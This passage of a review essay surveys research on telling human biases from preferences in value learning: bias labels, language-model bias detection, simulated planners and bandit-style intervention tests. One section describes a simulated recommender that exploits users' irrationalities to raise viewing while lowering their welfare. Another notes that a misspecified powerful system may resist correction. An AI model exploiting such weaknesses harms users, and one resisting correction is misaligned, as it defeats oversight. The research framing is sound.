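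The disagreement affects how much information the labels must supply. If Veedrac is right, the categories already exist for the learner to find, and a label only has to identify them, much as one remark about which end of the scale is hot would settle how to read the thermometer. If Armstrong is right, the labels must either convey the human way of interpreting people or lead the learner to a copy of it. Neither offers evidence that decides between these views, though language models, which have been trained on most of D′, now make some of the disagreement testable.

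### Cases that people would label differently

Both scenarios assume that the people writing D know what to put in it. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares three situations in which one detail changes what people will pay for chocolate. In the first, the familiar anchoring experiment, the detail is a number. In the second, people pay a very rude vendor less than an ordinarily polite one. In the third, one batch of chocolates is delicious and the other is disgusting.

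The behaviour has the same form each time, but Armstrong, who did not survey anyone, expects people to judge it differently. He thinks almost everyone would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the taste a preference. They would disagree about the effect of the vendor's manners, which don't change the chocolate but may be a fair reason to shop elsewhere.

*Normative assumptions*, another of his essays, varies the middle case. A vendor compliments or insults the buyer in private, and in a further version the whole exchange, including the price, is broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the response to the public insult perfectly rational and place the response to the private one somewhere between that and a bias. He explains that calling an effect a bias means judging that some difference between two situations should not have mattered. Someone who prefers cereal to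 curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch is not inconsistent, because we accept that the time of day matters. He suggests that we make these judgements with the help of stories about ourselves, in which we treat a few large emotions as our own and small isolated urges as quirks. The standard anchoring experiment takes place in a calm room with meaningless numbers, so there is no emotion to justify the effect.

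Economists have a more formal test for irrationality, the money pump, a series of trades that a person accepts one by one and that leaves them steadily poorer. A commenter on the essay points out that this test relies on the same judgement. Someone who enjoyed anchoring on numbers might happily pay for the experience, as other people pay for a film. We dismiss this explanation because people don't care about experiencing anchoring, but that is a claim about psychology and doesn't follow from the trades.

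Flattery in human feedback is a version of the vendor's compliment. A rater who prefers the response that praises their essay may be making a mistake about the essay's quality, or may simply want encouragement. A learner given labels only for the clear cases, the random number and the taste of the chocolate, could classify flattery either way. Adding flattery to D requires somebody to decide whether it is a bias, and if the labellers disagree, collecting more labels from them will measure the disagreement without resolving it. The cases that are easiest to label are therefore the least helpful for cases like flattery, where developers most need guidance.

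### Why labels still need behaviour

Even if the labels were good and the learner had learned D′ perfectly, it still couldn't determine whether a particular person prefers milk or dark chocolate. Two people can have all the same biases and opposite tastes, so even a complete psychology of bias wouldn't distinguish them. The learner would need evidence from what the person does or says, or a label about what that person wants ("she prefers dark").

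Behaviour is also needed to find out how strong a bias is. In the chocolate auction of the previous section, the person bid €50 for milk chocolate after hearing the number 60 and €30 after hearing 0. The label "the number's effect is a bias" implies that this effect should be removed, but doesn't determine what the person would bid without it. If the high number raised the bid by €10 and the low one lowered it by €10, the chocolate is worth €40 to this person. If only the high number had an effect, the chocolate is worth €30, and if only the low one did, it is worth €50. Psychology papers might supply the average effect, but this person may be more suggestible than average. A single bid from this person without hearing any number would show what the chocolate is worth to them, provided that nothing else distorts the bid.

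That bid would have been far less informative without the label, because a learner that treated the number's effect as a real pleasure would have had no basis for taking the undisturbed bid as the true value. Labels and behaviour therefore provide different information, and neither can replace the other. In the optimistic scenario, a learner would need only a few labels and could then get most of the remaining information from behavioural data, which is easy to collect.

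### Who checks the labellers

Labels of bias are also human judgements, and people can be biased about biases. *Normative assumptions* considers a system that learns to discount lies by training on a database in which people have marked lies and half-truths. Armstrong objects that this is still just asking humans, only less directly. Someone who misleads us by saying "I am not racist" can mislead us again when we ask whether that statement was true. If other people do the labelling, we are judging one group's statements by another group's opinions, which have their own biases. He asks whether anyone would accept the result as the definition of human values. He thinks the procedure would have some use, but would probably go badly wrong in unusual cases.

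Armstrong instead proposes that people first choose the main emotions and narratives they think matter, and train a system to recognise these in others. The system need not be very good at this, since people are not very good at it either. It would study what people say about themselves and one another only after that, draw its own conclusions about which statements to trust, and ask for feedback on them. Armstrong concedes that this is still learning from human labels. He suspects it would be more stable than letting a system form its own categories, but reports no experiment.

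Labels can correct a reward model even if they are fallible, as long as they are wrong in different ways from the feedback they correct, so the regress is not fatal. If labellers are as impressed by padding as the raters were, they will mark few choices of padded answers as biased, and their labels will seem to confirm that those answers are better. Labellers told to watch for padding may catch many more. The database looks equally authoritative in both cases, so its quality has to be checked some other way, such as with a task whose answer is known. For a similar reason, Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's 2020 essay, suggests comparing what people approve of with what they do, since many biases affect the two differently.

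### What language models recognise

In 2020 the learner that reads D′ was hypothetical. Developers now train language models on much of what people have written about psychology, and the models can define biases such as anchoring on request. The optimistic scenario also requires a model to recognise a bias in new cases, distinguish it from unbiased behaviour that looks similar, and treat writing about biases as information about errors.

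*From Weights to Words* (2026) offers some encouragement. It concerns inferring preferences from choices between options that may differ in thousands of ways, a problem that choices alone leave badly underdetermined. When researchers asked language models to explain a choice in words, the models reliably gave reasonable explanations that suited the subject, which suggests that they had picked up in training a sense of what people usually care about. Armstrong hoped D would make roughly this kind of knowledge usable. But a plausible reason for a choice may not be the real one, and the person may not endorse it.

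The highest scores for recognising biases come from Lemieux, Behr and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Detection Using Advanced Prompt Engineering*. They gave Mixtral, a mid-sized open model, explicit directions for finding each of six biases and fallacies, based on the typical reasoning behind them, and reported accuracy between 96% and 100%. On circular reasoning, Mixtral classified all 373 texts correctly. With a plain request, it got 209 right, and the much larger Llama 3 70B got 150 right. A good description seems to have helped a lot. The absolute figures are less reliable, because the annotators judged answers that the model had already given, and most of the texts in the comparison contained no bias, so a model that always answered "no" would also have scored well.

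In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) set a harder test. They asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, to search 50 news articles for "triggers", passages likely to set off one of nine biases in a reader. The models received a one-line definition of each bias and zero, three or ten annotated articles. The articles average about eight triggers each, so ten articles provide roughly 80 marked cases.

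Fettach and De Bie scored the answers with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. When naming the biases in an article, the models scored between 0.45 and 0.62 without examples and between 0.64 and 0.69 with ten. Two trained annotators, scored against each other, reached 0.745. Three examples were too few to help most of the models significantly. When locating the passages and grouping them into triggers, the best model scored 0.22 and the annotators 0.50. Even the good scores are partly due to one trigger, the repetition that makes a claim feel true, which occurs in 45 of the 50 articles. Without it, the models' scores for naming biases stay fairly close to the annotators', but their scores for locating them fall to between 0.12 and 0.16, while the annotators score 0.44.

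The models tended to mistake citing a source for authority bias. The annotators' rules count a cited expert as a trigger for authority bias only if the expert's standing takes the place of evidence. On average, the models found authority bias in 30 articles, while the agreed labels put it in 19. Many of the passages they marked for it were ones that no annotator had marked for anything. Of these passages, 59% contained a word or phrase such as "expert" or "according to", compared with 26% of random stretches of text. In one article with no triggers, all six models marked a sentence that merely attributed a fact to a public health agency.

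Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models respond to surface cues instead of the mechanism that makes a passage manipulative. Learned categories fail in the same way in the pessimistic scenario, where they work for typical examples but break down when the cue appears without the bias or the bias without the cue. The conclusion is less certain because the annotators worked from a detailed codebook and the models did not, so fuller instructions might have removed many of the errors. Considerable disagreement between the annotators also makes it less certain. One found negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11, even though the researchers had already dropped the biases that annotators could not reliably tell apart.

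*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) examines the separate question of how models respond to writing about biases, using two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. That choice shows only that people like more money, but GPT-4o inferred a preference for Tenits in every run, and both models then leaned towards the chosen currency in their own decisions.

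In another of their experiments, the models accepted or rejected coin-toss bets after reading a summary of a research paper on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Without a summary, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.09 times the weight of gains. This rose to 1.79 after a summary that reported strong loss aversion and treated it as a bias, and was 1.04 after one that reported almost none. Qwen showed the same pattern but a much smaller difference, with 1.17 after the first summary and 1.05 after the second.

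The models seem to have treated a reported error as behaviour to imitate, which would be close to Armstrong's fear about how a learner would read psychology. The instructions weaken this evidence, because they told the models to answer using only the supplied text, and a model could reasonably have taken that as a request to bet as the people in the paper did. A model could also copy a decision that it would identify as a mistake if asked, and Yechiam and Tarabeih did not ask the models which decisions were mistakes.

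A model may also make human-like choices without reaching them the way people do. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between standard and premium versions of many products, with a sentence presenting the purchase as a treat or a routine need. All 12 chose the premium version more often when it was a treat, as people do. According to the economic theory that the study used, people do this because a treat makes them attend more to quality and less to price. In the ten models where the researchers could measure this, only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both shifts. The study compared the models with a theory of human choice, since no people answered the same questions. Still, the result is a reason for caution about substituting a model's own reactions for Armstrong's Human Agency Interpreter.

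These studies support a modest version of the optimistic scenario. A short definition and some dozens of examples get a language model most of the way to human agreement on whether a well-known bias is present in a text, and a learner that knew nothing of D′ could hardly do that. The studies provide much less evidence about new cases. Every bias they tested has a name and a large literature, so a model could do fairly well by matching texts to textbook descriptions. A better test would use effects that no textbook lists, or effects that are errors in one setting and reasonable in another. The cited experts in the news articles come closest to the second kind, and the models handled them poorly. None of the studies went on to recover what a particular person wanted, which is the purpose of separating bias from preference.

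### Knowledge of biases as a means of exploitation

A system that learns which human judgements are errors also learns where people are easy to manipulate. Gorman and Armstrong think this makes knowledge of irrationalities more dangerous than knowledge of preferences. A system that pursues its own goal and knows only people's preferences has to offer them something they value, whereas one that knows only their irrationalities can achieve its goal only by exploiting those irrationalities.

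They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and succeeds if the user watches it to the end. Five features of each video concern the user's preferences, such as genre, and five concern tricks, such as cliff-hangers. Let Δ_R be the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p the distance between its tricks and those that work on this user. The probability that the user watches to the end is

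exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

and the value of watching, compared with doing something else, is 10 − 100Δ_R². The tricks affect whether the user watches but add nothing to the value.

Averaged over 150 simulated users, a recommender that knew everything about the user and maximised viewing got about 77% of its videos watched but left users worse off, with an average value of about −2.4. A recommender that always picked the video the user would like best got 46% watched, with an average value of about +3. Two invented videos show how this happens. The first suits the user's taste well (Δ_R² = 0.07) but has few tricks that work on them (Δ_p² = 0.70), so it is worth 3 and has a 46% chance of being watched to the end. The second matches their taste slightly less well (Δ_R² = 0.124) but has well-chosen tricks (Δ_p² = 0.137), so it is worth −2.4 and has a 77% chance of being watched to the end.

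Gorman and Armstrong also ran recommenders that maximised viewing but started with partial knowledge. The one that knew only the user's preferences did the least harm at first, and the one that knew only their irrationalities did the most. They conclude that a system should learn human values directly, instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour. They think this learning must be at least "semi-supervised", with normative assumptions as the labelled data. Some of these assumptions are so ordinary that nobody thinks to state them, such as that a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. A complete list would be too complex to write by hand, so they expect developers to try some assumptions, watch what the system does and refine them. Until that process ends, the system has the wrong goals, and a powerful system may resist further correction.

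The advice about order is hard to follow for long, because a system that has data on people's behaviour and an accurate model of their preferences can work out much of their irrationality by comparing the two. In the simulation, every recommender that maximised viewing drifted towards the same −2.4 as it learned, whatever information it started with. The recommender that benefited users aimed instead to choose what they would like best. This suggests that labels of bias are safer in a system that uses them to correct its estimate of what people want than in one rewarded for what people do.

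Gorman and Armstrong also warn that a system's power over people may jump suddenly. A system may hold a great deal of text and data that it cannot yet connect to the world. Google's flu tracker, for example, might have counted a search about a nose still dripping after a fight as a sign of influenza. Once the system makes the connection, all that stored information becomes usable at once. The optimistic scenario relies on the same step, in which a few labels suddenly make the whole of D′ readable. If it works, the system would gain a detailed account of human weaknesses at about the same time as an account of what humans want.

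## Simulated people: known goals and deliberate interventions

Researchers cannot easily check whether a method has separated a real person's biases from their preferences, because nobody has an independent record of what that person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that experimenters who misjudge which irrationalities affect their subjects would also misjudge the subjects' goals, and would not discover the mistake. In a simulation, a researcher avoids this problem by choosing a goal and a flawed way of pursuing it, generating the resulting behaviour, and comparing the goal the learner infers with the chosen one. But simulated people have only the flaws that researchers give them, so a method that handles those flaws may still fail on real people.

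The outside information in the simulations below comes from tasks whose goal the learner knows, assumptions about how people plan, or interventions, in which a system changes what happens to a person and observes how they react. None of the simulations uses labelled examples of bias.

### Known goals in place of labels

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) simulated people walking through mazes. Each maze is a 14 × 14 grid with some walls, and seven of the squares carry a reward or a penalty. The walker can stay put or step in one of four directions, and a step sometimes slips sideways.

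One walker plans perfectly and five have a bias. Two of the five give too much weight to rewards they can reach soon. The "naive" one doesn't foresee this, and stops at a small reward on the way to a large one. The "sophisticated" one foresees it, and takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation. Of the other three, one looks only a few steps ahead, one overestimates how reliably its steps will go as intended, and one underestimates it. Each of the six also has a noisy version that follows the Boltzmann rule, under which better moves are more likely but not certain. This rule extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options.

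The learner's data show what a walker would do in every square. Shah and colleagues assume that a walker plans the same way in every maze, so the learner can't fit a different planner to each one. This assumption doesn't rule out the exact opposite of the walker's real goal, so the learner needs something more. Shah and colleagues tried two possibilities.

Their known-goal algorithm is given the walker's goal in 7,000 mazes. A neural network learns to predict the walker's moves from the maze and the goal, and so learns the walker's planner, including its biases. For another 1,000 mazes with unknown goals, the algorithm starts from a guess at the goal and adjusts it until the network's predictions match the walker's moves.

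The other algorithm is not given any of the walker's goals and assumes that the walker plans almost perfectly. It first trains the network on 7,000 simulated examples from a perfect planner. It then adjusts the network and its estimates of the goals together until they fit the biased walker's moves in 8,000 mazes.

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred goal by planning perfectly for it and measuring what fraction of the maximum possible true reward the plan earned. For comparison, they inferred goals with a network trained to imitate either a perfect planner or a Boltzmann planner and not adapted to the actual walker. Each figure is an average over walkers, and each walker's result is an average over ten runs.

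| How the learner models the walker | All 12 walkers | 6 without noise | 6 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from 7,000 known goals | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Starts near-optimal, then adapts | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann planner | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Assumes a perfect planner | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |

Both algorithms that learned the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption. The average advantage of known goals over the near-optimal start comes entirely from two walkers, the noisy versions of the two that overvalue nearby rewards. For these, known goals raised the score from about 76% to nearly 99%. Over the other ten walkers, the known-goal algorithm averaged 87.7% and the near-optimal start 88.4%. Shah and colleagues think known goals gave no advantage there because the known-goal algorithm did not start from a near-optimal planner, although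 most of the walkers were close to optimal. For most walkers, then, a true assumption about how people plan helped as much as 7,000 known goals, and the known goals helped most where the assumption fit poorly.

### Accurate predictions from worthless goals

Shah and colleagues also ran the algorithm that had no known goals without its near-optimal start, so it searched for any planner and goals that fitted the walker's moves. The goals it inferred earned 2.6% of the possible reward. But for all 12 walkers, it was the best learner at predicting moves in new mazes with the same goals but different wall positions. It predicted 69% of moves correctly on average, compared with 60% for the known-goal algorithm.

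Armstrong and Mindermann's proof allows for this, since a wrong planner can compensate for a wrong goal. Planning properly for the inferred goal removes the compensating planner and exposes the error. The model's success on new mazes didn't reveal the problem, because it used the same faulty planner there. Machine-learning researchers usually choose between models by testing them on fresh data, which here would have led them to choose the model whose goals were useless.

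The two versions that produced 2.6% and 86.4% had the same data on the walkers and the same final stage of training, and differed only in their starting points. The assumption that people are nearly rational is not stated in the final stage. It entered through the initial values of a neural network and the first guesses at the goals, which someone looking for normative assumptions might easily overlook.

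### How many known goals?

The results disappointed Shah and colleagues because the neural network could only approximate planning. When they replaced it with an exact planner, the inferred goals for the perfect walker earned 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the known-goal algorithm. The exact planner wasn't fitted to any walker, but it averaged about 96% over the six walkers without noise, five of whom were biased. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximation lost more reward than learning the biases gained. But this holds only for the walkers without noise. Over the noisy ones, the exact planner averaged 48%, and it fell below 9% for two of them.

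We can't tell from the experiment how many known goals a learner needs, because the number was always 7,000. Each goal also came with unusually rich information. Identifying the seven squares that matter takes roughly 30 to 40 bits per maze, depending on the walls, so the learner received over 200,000 bits about goals, along with the walker's complete policy for each maze. We don't know how much of this information the learner needed.

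Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, later got better results from the same kind of information. They train a network on examples where both the behaviour and the goal are known, so that it infers the goal directly from behaviour instead of learning a planner and working backwards. With about 5,000 examples from the maze benchmark, this came close to the maximum and matched or beat the known-goal algorithm for all 12 walkers. Most of the shortfall in 2019 therefore seems to have come from the method rather than a lack of information in the known goals.

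Schwarzer and colleagues also varied the number of known-goal tasks, using a simulated robot arm. In the simpler task, the arm must reach a target, but in the demonstrations it circles the wrong spot. A score of 1 means a robot trained on the inferred goal ended at the target, and 0 means it ended no closer than it started. The average score was 0.81 with 80 training tasks, 0.89 with 320 and 0.93 with 1,280. A robot trained on the true reward scored 0.96. When the arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, the scores for the same numbers of tasks were 0.50, 0.71 and 0.78, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true reward.

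In those runs, the learner was told the reward at 10,000 sampled states for each training task. With 80 tasks, or 800,000 labelled states in total, it scored 0.81 for reaching. With 1,280 tasks and only 100 states per task, it scored 0.86 from 128,000 labelled states. This learner benefited more from a wide range of goals than from detailed information about a few.

The demonstrations didn't have to be attempts at the task. In one experiment, the arm only reached towards the place where the object should go, without picking anything up, and the inferred goals still led to a score of 0.82. A consistent error, such as always aiming to one side of the target, also did little harm, because the network could learn to undo it. Random error did more harm, because several different goals could then produce the same movement.

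Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough training data and a suitable network, their method does as well as the behaviour allows. The proof requires that the behaviour comes from the same distribution in training and in use, an assumption that all known-goal tasks rely on. This assumption seems doubtful for human feedback, because people who know that a question has a checkable answer may concentrate harder, and factual questions may not provoke the errors that people make about style or tone. Shah and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. Neither group tested the assumption on people. Schwarzer and colleagues cite earlier projects that did use human demonstrations with known goals, but those projects estimated particular features of a person's behaviour, such as its noisiness or the person's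 false beliefs about the effects of their actions.

### When mistakes are informative

Chan and colleagues show that a person who makes errors is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the learner knows exactly how the person errs. In their simplest example, a person chooses between an option worth θ, which is always positive, and an option worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first option, so the learner learns nothing about θ. A noisy person with a β of 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3. With enough choices, the learner can work out θ from the error rate.

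As with reward models, this works only if β is known, since a θ of 1 with a β of 2 would also give 88%.

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths in small random environments with 64 possible goals. They gave the learner the kind and strength each time. After 30 observed moves, the learner inferred the goal better from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one for seven of the eight kinds, at one or more strengths. Optimism about good outcomes helped most. The exception was a bias based on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which compresses large gains and losses and can give extra weight to losses.

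A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver wants to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the learner has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed, which takes 2 bits of information. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight, so watching one supplies less than 0.01 bits. When drivers plan only three steps ahead, those who care a lot about speed try to overtake by leaving the road, while those who care less merge normally, so watching one supplies about 1 bit. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

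All this depends on having the right model of the bias. When the learner assumed Boltzmann noise but the person had a different bias, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a bigger one further away. A learner that assumes only noise will conclude that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one. More observations of this kind would make it more confident in that mistake.

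An approximate model was often good enough to avoid this. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. The same was true when the learner mixed up two forms of short-sightedness, valuing future rewards less and planning only a few steps ahead. Labels that name a kind of bias may therefore be useful even if they don't state its strength. But Chan and colleagues gave the learner an equation for each bias, which contains far more information than a name. A learner that receives only the label "short-sighted" would have to get the equation from somewhere else.

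Chan and colleagues' results also help to explain why Shah and colleagues gained so little from learning biases. Chan and colleagues used exact models in their small environments, so they measured the benefit of modelling a bias correctly, while Shah and colleagues measured how much of that benefit an imperfect neural network could capture.

### A distortion that choices cannot reveal

A learner that doesn't know a person's goals and has no model of their bias could try to find out whether they are biased at all. *From Observation to Intervention* studies this for a user who is still learning from experience. The user repeatedly picks one of several options, and each pick succeeds or fails (a bandit problem). The user doesn't know each option's success rate, but has a range of plausible rates for it. Before each pick, the user draws a rate at random from each range and takes the option with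 the highest draw, which is called Thompson sampling. An AI system sees the user's picks, but not whether they succeed.

Suppose the user has a fixed distortion and notices a real success with probability u, but mistakes a real failure for a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to the user to succeed with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

If u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, four options that succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time seem to this user to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. An unbiased user could have four options that really do succeed at those perceived rates. If both users start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to pick any given option first. Whichever option they pick, they are equally likely to register a success, so their beliefs change in the same way and their next picks have the same probabilities. The same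 is true of every later pick, so a system that sees only the picks can never tell the two users apart.

The simulations agree with the proof. Standard classifiers, trained on 10,000 histories from each type of user, identified the biased type with an accuracy of 0.500, which is chance level. Histories of 800 picks were no more useful than histories of 25. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, scored between 0.488 and 0.507 on the histories.

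In the example, the distortion does limited damage because the third option is the best and also seems best to the user. But if v is greater than u, the order reverses. A user with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8 will gradually settle on the worst option, and will look exactly like an unbiased user who has found the best one. A system that recommends more of what this user picks would make things worse, while the user's loyalty would make its recommendations seem right. The classifiers did no better than chance on this case either.

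An observer who could see whether each pick succeeded did learn to distinguish the two users. Like the known goals in the mazes, the outcomes give the learner something to compare with the person's reaction. Some AI systems will have such information. A coding assistant may be able to run the program a user has just accepted, but a system that gives career advice will rarely find out how the advice turned out.

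### Making things fail on purpose

Confirmation bias is different because the distortion depends on what the user already believes. The paper's model assumes that the more the user expects an option to succeed, the more likely they are to take a failure for a success. Writing m for the success rate the user expects, the probability that a failure registers as a failure is at most

C(1 − m)^p

where C is positive and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, a user who expects success 90% of the time registers at most 1% of failures.

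This can trap the user, because each failure mistaken for a success raises the user's expectations and makes the next failure even less likely to register. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the user's starting beliefs, a biased user has some chance of staying with an inferior option forever. In one simulation, the options succeeded 50%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, and each user started out hopeful about the first and doubtful about the rest. Of 4,000 biased users, 1,824 got stuck on the first option. After 1,000 picks, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones by not choosing the best option.

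The same stubbornness lets a system detect the bias by making an option fail several times in a row. Suppose a user expects an option to succeed five times in six. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user in the simulation expects it to succeed about 23% of the time and will probably have switched to another option. A user who mistook all 16 failures for successes expects it to succeed about 95% of the time and picks it again.

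The paper tests two versions. In the coercive version, the system makes the option fail and forces the user to keep picking it. This version needed about 16 rounds to classify users with 95% accuracy. In the other version, the option still fails whenever users pick it, but they choose freely. This took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced only 9.6 failures on average instead of 16.1, because they could stop picking the option. The test was much faster than the proof guarantees, which is success within 260 rounds. For 75% accuracy, about five forced failures were enough in either version.

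These numbers apply to extremely biased users. With the settings in the main test (C = 0.01 and p = 2), a user who expects success five times in six registers the first forced failure as a failure less than once in 3,000 times. The paper also tested larger values of C, which make the bias weaker. If its other settings stayed the same, a user with C = 4 still misses eight in nine first failures. For such users, the free-choice version didn't reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds, while the coercive version took about 24. Qwen3-4B, playing the user, reported at most 35% of failures as successes. The paper has no measurements from people, but if their bias is closer to Qwen's than to the simulated user's, the quick results are little help in estimating how long it would take to detect.

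The proofs leave several cases open.

| | Fixed distortion | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| The system only watches | It cannot detect the bias | Nobody knows whether it can |
| The system forces failures | It learns nothing if the user always notices real failures; otherwise there is no guarantee | It can detect a strong bias in a confident user |

Forced failures can't expose some fixed distortions. A gloomy user, for example, might overlook a quarter of all successes but never overlook a failure. This user behaves like an unbiased user whose options succeed a quarter less often, and forcing a failure doesn't distinguish the two because both notice it. Forcing a success should, since only the gloomy user would sometimes overlook it, but the system would need to suspect this kind of bias to try it. An intervention tests for particular biases, so someone has to decide beforehand which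 ones are worth testing for.

### The cost to the user

The paper acknowledges that sixteen failures in a row would drive most people away from a real product. It calls for a strict ban on fabricated outcomes, and for tests that use genuine counter-evidence in low-stakes settings where people have consented. It also notes that detecting a bias does not correct it or make the user better off.

Consent complicates the test, because a person who has been told that some failures will be staged has good reason to ignore a run of them. So does anyone who suspects a technical fault. Both would keep picking the option, and the test would classify them as biased even though they had judged the situation correctly. Genuine counter-evidence avoids this problem, but the system has to wait for it or find it.

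Even a test that is right 95% of the time can mislead when the bias is rare. Suppose one user in 20 has the bias and the test is equally accurate for users with and without it. Out of 1,000 users, it will flag about 47 of the 50 biased users and about 47 of the 950 unbiased ones. About half of the people it flags would not have the bias, and a system that overrode these unbiased users' choices would be ignoring what they want.

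A language model might run such a test in practice. When Qwen3-4B read the histories along with a record of the forced failures, its yes-or-no answers had an accuracy of 0.68 for the coercive version and 0.55 for the free-choice version. Its confidence scores were more informative, at best ranking a biased user above an unbiased one 92% of the time. The model detected a difference between the two types of user but set the cutoff between them in the wrong place.

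### The assumed user as outside information

The forced-failure test is still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which covers rigged situations too. The test works because the paper allows only two kinds of user. Both use Thompson sampling and start with the same beliefs, and they differ only in whether they distort failures in one particular way. Continuing to pick a failing option is therefore a sign of confirmation bias in these users, but in real people it could also come from habit, a taste for risk, loyalty or a change of goals. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees hold only "relative to the assumed model class".

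The model also assumes that users want real successes, not the feeling of success. Few people would object to this if the options are medical treatments. But if the options are films, and a "failure" is a film that the critics disliked, then a user who enjoys it anyway has made no mistake. Forcing more failures can't show whether the user's experience distorts the reward or is the reward, because that depends on what the user cares about. The assumption is normative in Armstrong's sense and is built into the definition of the problem.

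Pooling data from many users could reduce the need to intervene. If they all face the same options, the system might learn from their combined behaviour how good the options are, and could then save its tests for the users it still can't classify. But if the options can vary without limit from user to user, a population of biased users can look like a population of unbiased ones. The assumption that users share an environment would also have to come from outside the data.

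*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on such assumptions even when nobody has a lasting bias. In the paper, an observer watches a person gradually learn what they like. One of the two assumptions it compares is that the person's average loss from not picking the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the person by guessing that the person's latest choice is their favourite. But no method can reliably recover how much the person values the other options, because someone who has settled on a favourite gives no further evidence about the rest.

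The other assumption is that the person's estimates of the options become accurate, but they always choose with Boltzmann noise. Such a person keeps occasionally picking options other than their favourite, and picks the better ones more often. An observer who knows β can therefore recover the value of every option, up to a constant added to all of them, from how often the person picks it. Chan and colleagues found this advantage of noisy choosers, which again depends on knowing how the noise works. Someone who picks their second-favourite film once a month could fit either assumption. An observer who makes the first would treat that choice as a leftover from learning and weak evidence of how much the person likes the film, while an observer who makes the second would use it to estimate how much they like it.

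## Studies of real people: approval, framing and better-informed choices

Someone who watches their second-favourite film once a month could tell an observer how much they like it. Sammy Martin suggests using evidence of this kind by comparing what people do with what they approve of, including actions that an AI system proposes. Martin assumes that the same preferences and beliefs produce both, but that people turn them into actions by one process and into verdicts by another. Under this assumption, whatever the actions and verdicts have in common comes from preferences and beliefs, and any difference between them must be bias. For example, people discount the future more steeply in what they do than in what they say they want, so a learner could treat the extra impatience as an error.

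Martin expected a learner with both channels to still need labels for what counts as a bias, though perhaps far fewer, and called the size of the reduction an empirical question. A first step would be to train one system on people's behaviour and another on their approval, then see how often the two act differently.

### What a disagreement between the channels reveals

The padded example shows how far the comparison can go. Suppose that people in a hurry pick the padded response with log-odds of 1. When they review the same two responses at leisure, the log-odds that they approve of the padded one over the other are 0.4. If Δ is the true gap between the responses, and b₁ and b₂ are the biases in choosing and in approving, then

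Δ + b₁ = 1 and Δ + b₂ = 0.4

Subtracting one from the other gives b₁ − b₂ = 0.6, so at least one channel is biased, but the learner can't determine which. Approval may be unbiased, in which case Δ is 0.4. Δ may instead be 0, as in the original example, if padding still impresses people on review, but less than it did at first. Or Δ may be 1, if people who like long answers are reluctant to admit it.

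The label "approval is sound where length is concerned" would settle the matter for every comparison in which length plays a part. One such statement would be enough for all biases if approval were sound on every subject. But if approval is sound about length and not about flattery, somebody has to judge it separately for each kind of effect, and most of the work saved has to be done after all.

When b₁ and b₂ are equal, both channels give the same log-odds, so the learner has no reason to suspect bias. Martin acknowledges that approval with the same bias as action makes the estimates more accurate without making them less biased. The comparison can also fail if switching from acting to approving changes people's preferences or beliefs more than it changes their biases.

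Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, draw a more cautious conclusion from such conflicts, that the learner should become less certain. Their example is Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have praised the toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to cake in weak moments. A system that learned from her words and one that learned from her meals would each be confident, and at least one would be wrong. Multiplying the likelihoods from the two sources, the usual way to combine evidence, works badly here because every candidate reward is very improbable according to one source or the other.

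Suppose an assistant is booking a flight for Alice, who can choose a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 or a one-hour flight for $9. Alice has said she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she usually preferred cheap ones. The assistant should treat every trade-off between money and time as one she might hold, including those that would make one of the two middle flights best for her, and ask her before it books.

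A learner that works this way needs labels mainly where the channels disagree, which could save a lot of labelling. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the learner to be confident about behaviour that both channels favour, but they note that this is a problem if the behaviour is undesirable. They tested their method only in a toy environment, so their results don't show how often people's words and actions share a mistake.

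### What Twitter users said they wanted

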